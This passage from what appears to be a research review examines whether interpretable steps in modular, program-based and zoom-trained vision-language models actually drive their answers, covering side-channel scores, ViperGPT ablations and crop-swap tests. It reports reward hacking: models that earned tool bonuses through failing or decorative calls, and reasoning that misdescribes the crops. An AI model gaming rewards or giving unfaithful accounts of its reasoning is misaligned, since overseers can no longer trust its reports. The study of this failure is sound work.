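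The consistency method also improved generalization on text. Gupta and colleagues held out of training all questions that look for a maximum or minimum after a filter step, and the method raised their modular model's F1 on these questions from 55.6 to 62.3. On unfamiliar kinds of arithmetic, it raised F1 from 29.5 to 47.2. MTMSN, a black-box model, scored 59.3 and 44.1 on the same two tests. The modular model therefore generalized better than the black box only after the extra training, and its lead of about three points on each test could be chance.

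### Turning the side channel off

These remedies improve the readable steps, but they don't measure how much a system relies on an opaque path. Research on concept bottleneck models has produced a direct way to measure that reliance. These models predict an answer from human-named concepts such as "gray hair", so their accuracy suffers if the concepts leave out something important. Many designers therefore add a side channel, an unreadable path that carries information to the answer without going through the concepts. It has much the same purpose as extract-answer in an NMN.

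Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe all these designs with one formula. For an input x, concepts c, side channel z and answer y,

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

where the sum runs over the possible values of c and z. This is the default mode. In bottleneck mode, p(z), which is the same for every input, replaces p(z | x). The side channel still supplies a value, because the last part of the model expects one, but the value carries no information about the input. Designers can take the average over the training data or let the model learn a fixed value.

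The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the model gives the same answer with the side channel on and off. If switching the side channel off changes the answer for 300 of 1,000 photographs, the score is 70%.

The score also limits how much a side channel can help. Whenever the default mode is right and the bottleneck mode is wrong, their answers must differ. With accuracies A and B for the two modes, it follows that

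SIS ≤ 1 − |A − B|

so a side channel that adds 10 points of accuracy has to change at least 10% of the answers. It may change many more, since it can also replace one wrong answer with another or spoil a right one.

A high score doesn't always show that the answers came from the concepts. If both modes answer "young" for 80% of faces but their answers are otherwise unrelated, they will still agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The score also misses changes in confidence, such as when the side channel raises the probability of "young" from 0.55 to 0.95 without changing the answer.

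### How precise is the score?

Researchers can only estimate SIS from a sample. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average over n independent examples is off by ε or more:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

For a measured score of 60% on 1,000 examples, they give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. That is too narrow. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving gives

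ε = √(ln 40 / 2n) = √(3.689 / 2000) = 0.043

so the interval is about 55.7% to 64.3%. An error of 2 points would put the right side at 0.90, which guarantees almost nothing, and bringing the margin down to 2 points would take about 4,600 examples. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it makes no assumption about the true score, but the usual normal approximation still gives a margin of 3 points. The slip doesn't affect their experiments, though it matters to anyone who uses the example to choose a sample size.

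### Why models use a side channel they don't need

A side channel can supply information that the concepts lack. It can also make up for a last step that is too simple to use the concepts properly, and Debot and Marra illustrate this with the XOR function. Two concepts are each 0 or 1, and the answer is "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. The concepts determine the answer completely, but a linear formula can't compute it. Suppose the formula answers "yes" when w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b is above 0. The two "yes" cases require

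w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0

which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two "no" cases require

b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, a contradiction.

A side channel lets the model get around this. One opaque number is 1 when only the first concept is present, another is 1 when only the second is, and the linear formula adds them. Every answer is now right, but the reasoning happens in the neural network that produces the opaque numbers.

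Debot and Marra therefore separate two kinds of interpretability. A model has functional interpretability if a person can follow its last step, for example because the step is linear or a logic rule. It has representation interpretability if its answers depend only on readable inputs. The linear XOR model has functional interpretability but lacks representation interpretability. Requiring a simple last step can thus shift more computation into the side channel, much as removing the sorting modules from an NMN can shift computation into the find module.

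The same thing happens when models add handwritten digits, one of the two test tasks. The concepts are the two digits, which are all the information a model needs. But a linear yes-or-no formula for "the sum is 5" would have to accept (0, 5) and (5, 0) while rejecting (0, 0) and (5, 5), which is impossible for the same reason as XOR. Models with a linear last step were accurate only when they depended on the side channel.

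Models with a neural network as the last step did not need the side channel for that reason, but they still used it when Debot and Marra trained them only for accuracy. The training objective did not favor the concepts over an equally accurate opaque path.

### Penalizing the side channel

The remedy is to add the difference between the two modes to the training objective. Training then minimizes the usual errors plus

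β · D(default mode, bottleneck mode)

where D can be the same symmetric divergence that Gupta and colleagues used for pairs of questions. Because D compares probabilities, it also registers the changes in confidence that SIS misses. A larger β makes the model rely more on concepts, at some cost in accuracy if the concepts are incomplete.

On digit addition, models with a neural last step could then stay accurate without the side channel. A model built from logic rules became nearly perfect on both accuracy and SIS once Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree.

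The other dataset, CelebA, has 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Models predicted whether a face was male, young or attractive from other attributes, which don't contain all the necessary information. Models trained only for accuracy again had low scores, and the penalty raised their scores. For models with a linear last step, the highest accuracy with the penalty was 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without it. When predicting "young", the penalized model gave its large weights to concepts such as gray hair, while the other model gave many of its largest weights to unnamed side-channel numbers.

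The loss of 0.19 points applies to the most accurate penalized model, which may still rely partly on the side channel, so it is not the loss from giving up the channel altogether. Stronger penalties cause larger losses.

Randomly switching off the side channel during training, as described earlier, also raised SIS, but by less. Random switching trains a model to answer without the side channel, while the penalty discourages it from giving a different answer when the side channel is on.

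### Scores that measure something else

Several older measures look similar but can miss reliance on a side channel. The completeness score estimates how much of the relevant information the concepts contain. Debot and Marra describe a linear model that puts all its weight on one opaque number, which only re-encodes the concepts. The model's completeness score is perfect, but its weights don't show how any concept affects the answer.

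Leakage measures check whether predicted concepts carry information beyond their true values. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed one such measure for several architectures. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM's near-zero score doesn't rule out reliance on an opaque path, because ECBM predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, and extra information in the concepts would therefore do little to help its predictions.

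### Is a side channel always bad?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers should control the information a model uses beyond its concepts instead of trying to eliminate it. Real sets of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts may be too inaccurate to be useful. In a test of identifying bird species with only 22 concepts, a model without a side channel got 47.6% right. A model with a side channel of 500 opaque numbers got 73.3% right and predicted the concepts about equally well.

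Experts should also be able to correct such a model. If it misses a bird's black wings, setting that concept to "yes" should improve the answer. Large side channels can make these corrections almost useless, because the model has learned to answer without using the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training objective that sets every concept to its true value and penalizes the wrong answers the model still gives. The model then learns to use the concepts as well as the side channel, so corrections work again.

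With this objective, the model also weighted the concepts much as the model without a side channel did. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five highest-weighted concepts, compared with 2.0 without the objective. Two separately trained models without side channels shared 4.5.

This is good evidence that a side channel need not make the concepts useless, but not that the concepts explain the answers. If turning off the side channel reduced accuracy to the simpler model's 47.6%, at least 25.7% of the answers would have to change. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still get much of its information through the side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga replies, in effect, that when concepts are missing, a model without a side channel doesn't fully explain the task either and makes more mistakes.

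Which argument is stronger depends on the use. A birdwatcher who wants a likely species and a way to correct it should prefer the side channel. Someone who must give all the grounds for a decision can't use a model that gets some of them from 500 unnamed numbers.

### Could the score work for extract-answer?

An NMN with extract-answer can be run in a bottleneck mode by forbidding that module and using the parser's best remaining program. Suppose the parser sends 300 of 1,000 questions to extract-answer, and the readable programs give the same answer for 180 of them. The score, which is the share of all answers that stay the same, would be 88%. Users get no steps for 30% of the answers, but only 12% of the answers depend on the black box. Both figures would help a designer decide whether to keep the module.

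The score would miss the less visible path through the encoder. Training may have left a mark on the right answer in the encoder's vectors, and find can still pick it up when extract-answer is forbidden. The two modes might then agree because both use the same opaque reasoning. An NMN lacks two safeguards against this that Debot and Marra used in their models. They rounded each concept to yes or no, and they kept errors in the final answer from changing how the model predicts concepts.

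Concepts in these models also have labels, whereas module outputs usually don't. If the `find` module should return all the dogs but returns only the black ones, an agreement score of 100% would show that the answer came from the readable program, but the program would still be misleading, so a designer would also need the faithfulness score.

### Opaque parts that exchange readable text

Another approach accepts that the parts are opaque and restricts what they can pass to each other. Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020), in *Text Modular Networks*, built ModularQA, which answers a complex question by asking simpler ones. For "How many years did it take for the services sector to rebound?", it works as follows:

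| Step | Sub-question | Answered by | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In what year did the services sector rebound? | reading model | 2003 |
| 2 | When did the services sector start to take a dip? | reading model | 2002 |
| 3 | diff(2003, 2002) | calculator | 1 |

The reading model is a large neural network trained on SQuAD, a dataset of simple factual questions about passages. Like extract-answer, it is a black box, but each call covers only one step. A separate network, the question generator, writes each sub-question from the original question and the sub-questions and answers so far. The calculator receives only the two years, so if step 2 had returned 2000, the result would have to be 3. No shared vectors can carry the final answer outside the text, so this guarantee is much stronger than an NMN's.

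Khot and colleagues generated the training sub-questions automatically. For a question about a difference, they searched the passage for pairs of numbers that would give the right answer. Another network, trained to write SQuAD-style questions for a given answer, then proposed questions for each number. They kept only the questions that the reading model answered correctly and trained the generator on the resulting chains. The method still relies on rules for each type of question, much like the hints for NMNs, but it produces sub-questions that the existing reading model can answer.

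The table gives F1 scores for ModularQA and for a leading black-box system of the time, which was NumNet+V2 on DROP and Quark on HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions typically combine facts from two paragraphs.

| Test | ModularQA | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| DROP, questions in scope | 87.9 | 91.6 |
| DROP, comparisons only | 81.0 | 94.5 |
| DROP, with 20% of the training questions | 87.0 | 85.4 |
| DROP, slightly altered test questions | 63.3 | 56.2 |
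| HotpotQA | 61.8 | 75.5 |

ModularQA scored lower than black-box systems, by 3.7 points on DROP and 13.7 on HotpotQA. Khot and colleagues suspect that some of the HotpotQA gap comes from patterns that let a system guess the answer without combining the facts. ModularQA scored higher than the black box on the altered DROP questions, which make such guessing harder, though only 239 of them were in its scope.

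ModularQA also outperformed an earlier NMN, scoring 92.5 F1 against 79.1 on the questions both could handle. That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of exchanging text, because ModularQA's reading model was also larger than the NMN's encoder.

ModularQA's sub-questions usually made sense. Khot and colleagues checked 28 correct answers, and 93% had a valid chain of reasoning. The choice of chain is harder to inspect. ModularQA searches through many possible chains and ranks them partly with another neural network, which was trained to recognize chains that lead to right answers. Without this search, F1 on DROP fell from 87.9 to 60.2. A user can check every step in the top-ranked chain but can't see why it was ranked above the others. In half of the errors that came from bad sub-questions, the ranking network had favored a wrong chain.

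ModularQA's coverage is also limited, with only 18.7% of DROP's training questions in scope. The reading model returns a single piece of text, so ModularQA can't get a list of touchdowns from it and count them. On HotpotQA, 65% of the errors came from sub-questions that had several answers or needed a yes or no.

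## Where does the accuracy of generated visual programs come from?

ModularQA needed a network trained to break questions into steps. Visual programming avoids this training by using a general-purpose language model to write the steps as code, which ready-made vision models then carry out.

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg. The language model GPT-3 receives a few example questions with hand-written programs, then writes a program for a new question without access to the image. An interpreter runs the program line by line and displays each step's inputs and outputs. The program can call 20 modules, which are either neural networks, such as an object detector, or ordinary Python functions, such as one that crops an image.

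Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, let the language model write any Python code it liked. They used Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, and gave it a description of the available functions. For "How many black cats are in the image?", a simplified program looks like this:

```
cats = image.find("cat")
black_cats = [c for c in cats if c.verify_property("cat", "black")]
return len(black_cats)
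```

The `find` function calls an object detector, `verify_property` calls a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, and `len` counts the items in a list. If the answer is wrong, a person can look at the cropped pictures in each list to find the mistake.

Each vision model learned its task separately, so training on final answers can't turn `find` into a detector of black cats, though it could in a neural module network. Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is true in that Python computes the answer from the displayed values, but those values can be wrong. For example, the program will count a black dog if the detector mistakes it for a cat.

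### A black box among the functions

ViperGPT has another function, `simple_query`, which sends an image and a question to a vision-language model (VLM) called BLIP-2. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *BLIP-2*, built it by connecting an existing image encoder to an existing language model. They left both unchanged and trained only a bridge between them, which turns the image into 32 vectors that the language model can process like words. BLIP-2 answers in text and shows no intermediate steps. Codex could therefore also write this program:

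```
return image.simple_query("How many black cats are in the image?")
```

This is the same kind of bypass as extract-answer in Text-NMN. Surís and colleagues meant `simple_query` for questions that can't be broken down further, such as "What animal is this?", but in one of the examples they gave Codex, they tell it to ask BLIP-2 directly about relations, such as what is in front of a horse. In other examples, the program sends BLIP-2 the whole question if `find` returns nothing.

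On GQA's questions about photographs, ViperGPT scored 48.1% and BLIP-2 alone scored 44.7%. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, they scored 51.9% and 45.9%. These gains could come from breaking questions into steps or from the other models that ViperGPT can call.

VisProg's results leave similar doubts. On a sample of GQA, its question-answering module, ViLT, scored 47.8% by itself, and VisProg scored 50.5% with a majority vote over five runs. A single run with randomly chosen example programs scored 48.2%, almost the same as ViLT, though a hand-picked set of examples reached 50.0%.

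For the photograph pairs in NLVR2, VisProg's programs only ask a VLM about each photograph and combine the answers with a formula. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) shows such a program for a sentence about laptops. The VLM gives a probability of 0.36 that a laptop in the left photograph is standing like a tent, and 0.07 for the right one. The probability that at least one photograph shows this is

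1 − (1 − 0.36) · (1 − 0.07) = 0.40

A person can check this arithmetic but can't see why the VLM answered 0.36.

The best evidence that ViperGPT's programs improve accuracy comes from RefCOCO, where the task is to find the object that a phrase describes. ViperGPT could not call `simple_query` for this task. It scored 72.0%, compared with 55.0% for the detector that `find` uses when run on its own. Surís and colleagues also disabled parts of the programs one at a time and found that the Python operations mattered about as much as the vision models.

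### Taking ViperGPT apart

Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, tried to separate BLIP-2's contribution from that of the rest of the system. Besides GQA and OK-VQA, they used VQAv2, which mostly tests basic perception, A-OKVQA, which requires common sense, and ScienceQA, which covers school science. The study is dated, since both Codex and BLIP-2 are far weaker than current models, but few others have examined the parts of a visual programming system so thoroughly.

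Surís and colleagues chose a different set of ViperGPT's functions for each benchmark. When Khandelwal and colleagues made all the image functions available for every benchmark, ViperGPT went from an average of 8.7 points ahead of BLIP-2 on GQA and OK-VQA to 0.8 points behind. They concluded that the original gains came from choosing modules for each task.

The published details support this conclusion only in part. The 8.7 points come from comparing ViperGPT's published scores with a new run of BLIP-2, which scored lower than BLIP-2's published results. Against those published results, the original lead was 4.7 points. ViperGPT's scores also fell, from 48.1% to 44.0% on GQA and from 51.9% to 37.2% on OK-VQA. The only function added for GQA queries GPT-3, so the change in functions may not explain the drop. Khandelwal and colleagues didn't have the original example programs for each task,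 which could also have lowered the scores.

The change was much larger on OK-VQA, where the original version could query only BLIP-2 and GPT-3. Its example program also passed the whole question to BLIP-2 to get a second guess. So ViperGPT got its best OK-VQA score with hardly any of the visual modules that make its programs readable.

Khandelwal and colleagues then tested the full system without BLIP-2, and BLIP-2 alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The systems produced their own answers in the first four columns and chose from a list in the last two. The BLIP-2-only row gives the result from the better of two prompts for each benchmark.

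| System | VQAv2 | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA | A-OKVQA, choices | ScienceQA, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 64.8 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| ViperGPT, all functions | 63.9 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 52.9 | 36.0 |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 55.0 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 44.9 | 43.1 | 33.2 |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 47.7 |

Without BLIP-2, ViperGPT kept an average of 84% of its performance on direct answers and 87% on multiple choice. Other functions can evidently stand in for BLIP-2. For example, `find` can be used to count objects.

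But the 84% depends heavily on how the answers were graded. Khandelwal and colleagues had a language model, InstructGPT, judge the direct answers, because the usual scoring rejects "riding a horse" when the expected answer is "horseback riding". With the usual scoring, the version without BLIP-2 kept only about 44%, and its score on A-OKVQA fell from 39.5% to 4.9%. Its answers may have been correct but worded differently, or InstructGPT may have accepted wrong answers. InstructGPT was right in 93% of the cases the researchers checked where the two methods disagreed, but they did not check answers from the version without BLIP-2.

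With BLIP-2 as its only module, ViperGPT kept 95% of its full performance on direct-answer questions and reached 122% of it on multiple-choice questions. The 95% figure hardly depends on the scoring method. It suggests that BLIP-2 could account for most of ViperGPT's performance, although the other modules could also answer many of the same questions.

Khandelwal and colleagues add that the BLIP-2-only programs often made a single call to BLIP-2. In those cases the program doesn't add to BLIP-2's reasoning or make it easier to inspect. They don't report how often this happened, so we can't infer from the 95% how well BLIP-2 works when a program breaks the question into steps.

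The 122% probably has less to do with reasoning than with how the systems chose from the list. BLIP-2 alone scored 26.2% on A-OKVQA with four choices, about what guessing would give, but 63.5% without choices. Given choices, it picked the option it gave the highest probability, whereas ViperGPT's programs produced a free answer and InstructGPT matched that answer to the closest option. A program with one call to BLIP-2 could therefore score much higher than BLIP-2 alone.

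Despite their near tie on GQA, ViperGPT and BLIP-2 also differed by type of question. ViperGPT got 68% of questions about logical combinations of objects right, compared with 62% for BLIP-2, but 53% of questions that offered a choice of categories, compared with 84% for BLIP-2. The appendix labels these figures failure rates, but they match the accuracy scores in the rest of the paper.

### Crashes and plain language

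Some of the generated programs did not run. The failure rate was 1% to 2% on VQAv2, GQA and OK-VQA, and 4% on A-OKVQA with direct answers. With multiple choice, it rose to 14% on A-OKVQA and 21% on ScienceQA. Most of the failed programs used an undefined name or a nonexistent property.

Crashes may explain why ViperGPT did worse on ScienceQA with all its functions (36.0%) than with BLIP-2 alone (47.7%). If failed programs always count as wrong, then 45.6% (36.0 / 0.79) of the full system's programs that ran, which were 79% of the total, gave the right answer. That is close to the BLIP-2-only score, although some of that version's programs may have crashed too. Current models write much more reliable code than Codex, so crashes should be less of a problem now.

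Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether the steps need to be code. In their alternative, InstructGPT generates questions in plain English, one at a time, for BLIP-2 to answer, then uses the answers to answer the original question. For example, when the original question is whether a woman is preparing fried food, InstructGPT first generates a question about what is in the image. After BLIP-2 outputs that she is making a salad, InstructGPT generates a question about whether the lettuce has been fried.

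On direct-answer questions, this method averaged 92% of the performance of ViperGPT restricted to BLIP-2. On multiple-choice questions, it outperformed that version of ViperGPT, scoring 63.0% against 58.9% on A-OKVQA and 64.6% against 47.7% on ScienceQA. Code is therefore not essential for accuracy, but the large lead on ScienceQA may come from InstructGPT's knowledge of science, which the BLIP-2-only programs had no access to.

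A reader also can't be sure from the steps that InstructGPT used BLIP-2's answers to write its own, whereas a Python program that returns the length of a list must use that list.

### Learning rules from pictures

VLMs have improved greatly since 2023. According to *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026), a fixed library of vision modules limited early visual programming systems, and newer ones write their own tools in Python. Ke and colleagues describe a broader move toward VLMs that plan and act by themselves. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine whether programs still help these stronger models.

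Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, on tasks where a system is given some pictures that follow a hidden rule and some that don't, then has to classify new ones. In their method, the VLM lists the objects, properties and actions in each picture. A search algorithm then looks for a short program that separates the two groups, such as "there is a round object". This explicit rule classifies new pictures based on what the VLM detects in them.

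Five open VLMs were more accurate with programs than without them in 20 of 25 comparisons across five datasets, and programs raised each model's average accuracy by between 5.5 and 13.5 points. Much of the improvement came from CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset of artificial scenes, where the VLMs alone scored between 46% and 50%, no better than guessing. The average gain was 26.7 points there and 3.9 points on the other four datasets. On COCOLogic, which has logical rules about real photographs, one model lost 7.8 points.

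In a further test, a language model received the same lists of objects and properties but no search algorithm. It did worse than the full method, so the gains came mainly from the search rather than from describing the pictures in words.

The strongest model in the study was GPT-5, which is now well behind the best models. It scored 78.5% on COCOLogic and 65.0% on CLEVR-Hans3 with high reasoning effort and no programs. A version using programs but no extended reasoning scored 81.8% and 68.3%, and used far less text. These leads of about 3 points could be due to chance, because they come from single runs and CLEVR-Hans3 has only three tasks.

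In one case, readable programs directly helped improve accuracy. Wüst and colleagues noticed that some programs for CLEVR-Hans3 relied on the colors red and gold, which had nothing to do with the intended rule. Removing those two colors from the list of properties raised accuracy by 13.3 points.

### Programs and language together

The Bongard problems, a set of puzzles from 1970, are a harder version of the same task. Each has six drawings that follow a rule and six that don't, and the solver has to state the rule. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with reasoning in plain language.

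In the first test, the model received the correct rule and ten labeled drawings, and had to classify two new ones. It could write a program with an adjustable threshold, such as how stretched a shape must be to count as "elongated", and an optimizer would find the best value for it. The table shows the percentage of drawings the model classified correctly.

| Model | Language | Programs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
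| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.5 | 82.1 | 86.5 |

Programs alone did slightly worse overall, but with Claude they scored higher than language on spatial problems (79.2% compared with 74.4%) and lower on problems about numbers (75.6% compared with 87.8%). The combined system used a program only if that program classified at least 90% of the labeled drawings correctly, and otherwise used language. It was more accurate, but some problems therefore had no program to inspect.

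In the second test, the models had to find the rule themselves. Claude solved 44 of 99 problems alone and 51 with the combined system, while people solve about 47 on average. This doesn't show that programs produced the gain, because the combined system proposed and tested 12 rules for each problem, and the study doesn't report how many problems Claude would solve by testing 12 rules in language alone. Both models are also old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current VLMs could do without programs.

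Langenfeld and colleagues make a separate argument for programs. When a program classifies drawings, its code is the rule that produced the result, whereas a model can output a rule such as "spirals" and still classify the drawings by something else.

### A very large gap

*Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger advantage. The system answers questions such as "Which soda has the least sugar?" by writing a program that selects the sodas, looks up the sugar in each and picks the lowest. On the Set-VQA benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model using this method answered 93.8% of questions correctly, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a VLM about ten times larger, scored 38.6% without programs.

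Their system could look up nutritional information in a database, so they gave the VLM the same information. The VLM's score rose only to 42.1%, which rules out missing facts as the main explanation.

Most of the remaining gap could come from training and from the choice of questions. Cheng and colleagues trained their system on 80,000 examples from the benchmark, while the VLMs had no training on it. They did not test a VLM trained on the same questions and answers without the programs. The benchmark also suits their system's operations, as CLEVR suits those of modular systems. For more than half of the examples, they generated a program first and then made a scene and a question to match it. The VLMs they tested were also well behind the best VLMs.

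The study is more informative about how to train a system to write programs. When Cheng and colleagues rewarded the system only for correct final answers, it got 86.1% of answers right, but only 79.5% of its programs matched the reference program. Some right answers must have come from programs that differed from the reference, which may have been equally valid or may have succeeded by luck.

They then also rewarded the intermediate results. Each step's score is an overlap ratio like the one for boxes in Visual-NMN, but it counts objects instead of measuring areas. A step that finds four of five sodas and nothing else scores 0.8. With this reward, 95.1% of programs matched the reference and accuracy rose to 93.8%. As with Text-NMN, training directly on intermediate steps improved them without lowering accuracy.

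Incorrect programs caused most of the remaining errors in Cheng and colleagues' results, although they attribute most of these errors to perception. Supplying perfect object detections raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, to 95.1%, which left 4.9% of answers wrong.

### Do programs still help newer models?

*VisualCoding* (2026) tested programs with much newer models, though still not the strongest available. Its system learns a reusable program for each family of visual tasks, improves it on labeled examples, and then runs it on new questions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system scored an average of 9.3 points higher across four benchmarks than an agent that calls tools as it goes. With the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the average gap was 25.1 points.

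The stronger model gained less, as one would expect if programs partly compensate for mistakes that better models make less often, but its 9.3-point gain is still substantial. Running the programs directly also worked better than showing them to the model as text or letting it decide when to call them. The comparison doesn't show how much the labeled examples contributed, or how either system compares with a VLM that answers in one step.

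## Do models that call image tools use what the tools return?

ViperGPT's program is complete before it runs, whereas many VLMs since 2025 write some reasoning, call a tool such as a zoom, receive the new image and then write more. Anyone can open the crops and see which part of the image the model selected. But the crops may not be steps toward its answer, because the model still has the whole image and can answer without using them.

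### Training a model to zoom

*DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, to zoom in on parts of an image as it reasons. After each passage of reasoning, the model either answers or outputs the corners of a box around a region. Software cuts that region out of the original image, enlarges it and adds it to the model's input. This can reveal details too small to make out in the whole image.

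The model learned through reinforcement learning. It made 16 attempts at each question, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. Nobody labeled the steps. The reward for an attempt was

R = R_acc + R_format + R_tool

where R_acc rewards a correct answer and R_format penalizes a badly structured response. R_tool is a bonus that an attempt earns only if its answer is correct and it zoomed at least once.

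Without the bonus, the model soon stopped zooming, much as a parser can settle on whichever route works early in training. Su and colleagues' model, Pixel Reasoner, also stopped using its visual operations, with the share of attempts that used one falling from about 55% to zero within 240 training steps. They solved this by adding a bonus for using the operations even when the answer is wrong, but only while the model uses them too rarely. If H is the target share of attempts and s is the current share for a question, each attempt that uses an operation earns a bonus proportional to max(H − s, 0).

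Neither bonus depends on what the crop shows. A DeepEyes attempt that zooms in on an empty patch of sky and then answers correctly from the whole image earns the full reward. Su and colleagues found a similar problem in a version of their model trained without examples of recovering from mistakes. It collected the bonus by making tool calls that often failed, then ignored the error messages and answered through text reasoning.

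The whole image therefore works as a side channel. Designers can't simply remove it, because the model needs it to decide where to zoom.

### Do the crops show the right thing?

The V\* test contains questions about small objects in high-resolution photographs, such as the color of a pair of slippers on a boat. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu et al., 2025) used it to check whether models crop the right region. GPT-4o judged whether each crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned. At least one crop passed for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's. This standard is lenient, since a crop showing one of two relevant objects also passes. Even so, about half of the correct answers had no relevant crop.

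Their own model, CodeV, crops images by writing Python code, and its training also rewards useful crops:

R = λ_acc · r_acc + λ_tool · r_tool

Here r_acc is the score for the answer, r_tool is the average score of the tool calls, and the weights make the answer count for more. On visual search questions, another VLM receives only the question and the crop. It gives the crop 1 if an object from the question is clearly visible, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. Hou and colleagues had found that judging the model's code and reasoning was unreliable and expensive, whereas a crop is easy to check.

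CodeV produced both a correct answer and a relevant crop on 68.0% of V\* questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes and 34.1% for Pixel Reasoner. On HR-Bench 8K, a similar test with larger images, CodeV answered 71.3% of questions correctly but produced both a correct answer and a relevant crop on only 13.3%.

### Swapping the crops

A model can also ignore a crop that shows the right object. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by replacing the crops with the wrong parts of the image. Accuracy on V\* fell by 1.1 points for DeepEyes and 1.6 for Pixel Reasoner, differences small enough to be due to chance. Leaving the crops unchanged and putting mistakes into the written reasoning lowered accuracy by 13.1 and 8.2 points, respectively.

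The wrong crops may have had little effect because the models ignored them, or because the models noticed the mistake and went back to the whole image. The text that follows the crop can help show which happened.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text a model writes after a tool call matches the returned image in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*. They let each model work on a V\* question until its first tool call, then returned either a crop centered on the target or a random crop without it. A language model judged whether the next passage described the target as visible. Human annotators agreed with its judgments on 95.6% of the replaced images they checked.

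The table shows percentages. FaithTwI is the model that Zhao and colleagues trained to correct these errors.

| Model | Target present, reported missing | Target absent, reported visible | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 | 50.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 | 70.8 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 | 55.2 |
| FaithTwI | 8.7 | 2.2 | 94.5 |

DeepEyes reported the target as visible almost regardless of the crop, so it was right half the time, no better than chance. It also reported the target as visible in 98.0% of plain black images. Pixel Reasoner did better on random crops, but it still reported the target in about 95% of plain gray or black images. CodeV, by contrast, usually reported a visible target as missing.

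DeepEyes often reaches an answer before it zooms in. On 88.0% of the questions, its first passage stated or clearly implied an answer, and the final answer was the same in 95.2% of those cases. For example, when asked about the color of a cart, DeepEyes wrote that the cart was green, chose that option and only then zoomed in. Pixel Reasoner gave an early answer on 21.8% of questions and CodeV on 8.2%, so their errors need a different explanation.

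### Why didn't CodeV read the crops it was rewarded for?

CodeV's judge scores the crop but never receives the text that comes after it. If the crop shows the slippers, the attempt earns its tool reward even if the model then writes that the slippers are missing. Zooming again doesn't lower the reward either, because r_tool is an average, so two good crops score (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, the same as one. An attempt with good crops and a correct final answer gets the full reward, whichever image the answer came from.

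This explains how the error could persist through training, but not how it began. It may have come from the 333,000 worked examples that CodeV imitated before reinforcement learning. Some of them contain a second round of tool use, so the model may have learned to call its first crop inadequate without learning when that is true. Neither study tested this.

Hou and colleagues ran their own swap test and reached a more favorable conclusion. Replacing the crops with random ones changed CodeV's reasoning in 82.7% of cases, compared with 5.2% for DeepEyes, and they concluded that CodeV relies on its tools. However, its final answer changed in only 8.9% of cases. The crops clearly influence what CodeV writes, but this doesn't show that it describes them correctly. Zhao and colleagues found that CodeV zoomed again in 76.2% of cases where the crop showed the wrong region, but it also did so when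 the target was in plain view, so the repeated zooming isn't good evidence of careful checking.

The two studies are hard to reconcile on how often CodeV zooms. Hou and colleagues report that it mostly made a single tool call on V\*, which doesn't fit a model that rejects most of its first crops and zooms again. CodeV's accuracy on V\* was also lower in the later study (80.6% vs. 84.8%). That study may have used different settings, so the 87.9% error rate may not hold for every setup.

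Liu and colleagues also rewarded good crops, but with a stricter test. A set of crops earned the reward only if another VLM could answer the question from the crops alone, and smaller crops earned more. Their model's crops were enough to answer 75.9% of the V\* questions on which it zoomed, compared with 41.0% for Pixel Reasoner. Yet replacing them with wrong crops lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points. This may be partly because the model noticed the bad crops, but this reward doesn't depend on what the model does with a good crop either.

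### Decorative tool use

If a model ignores its crops, taking the tool away should have little effect on its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also tested this. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and how often each model called the tool.

| Model | V\*: with tool | V\*: without | V\*: tool use | HR-Bench 8K: with tool | HR-Bench 8K: without | HR-Bench 8K: tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
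| DeepEyes | 81.8 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 99.9 |
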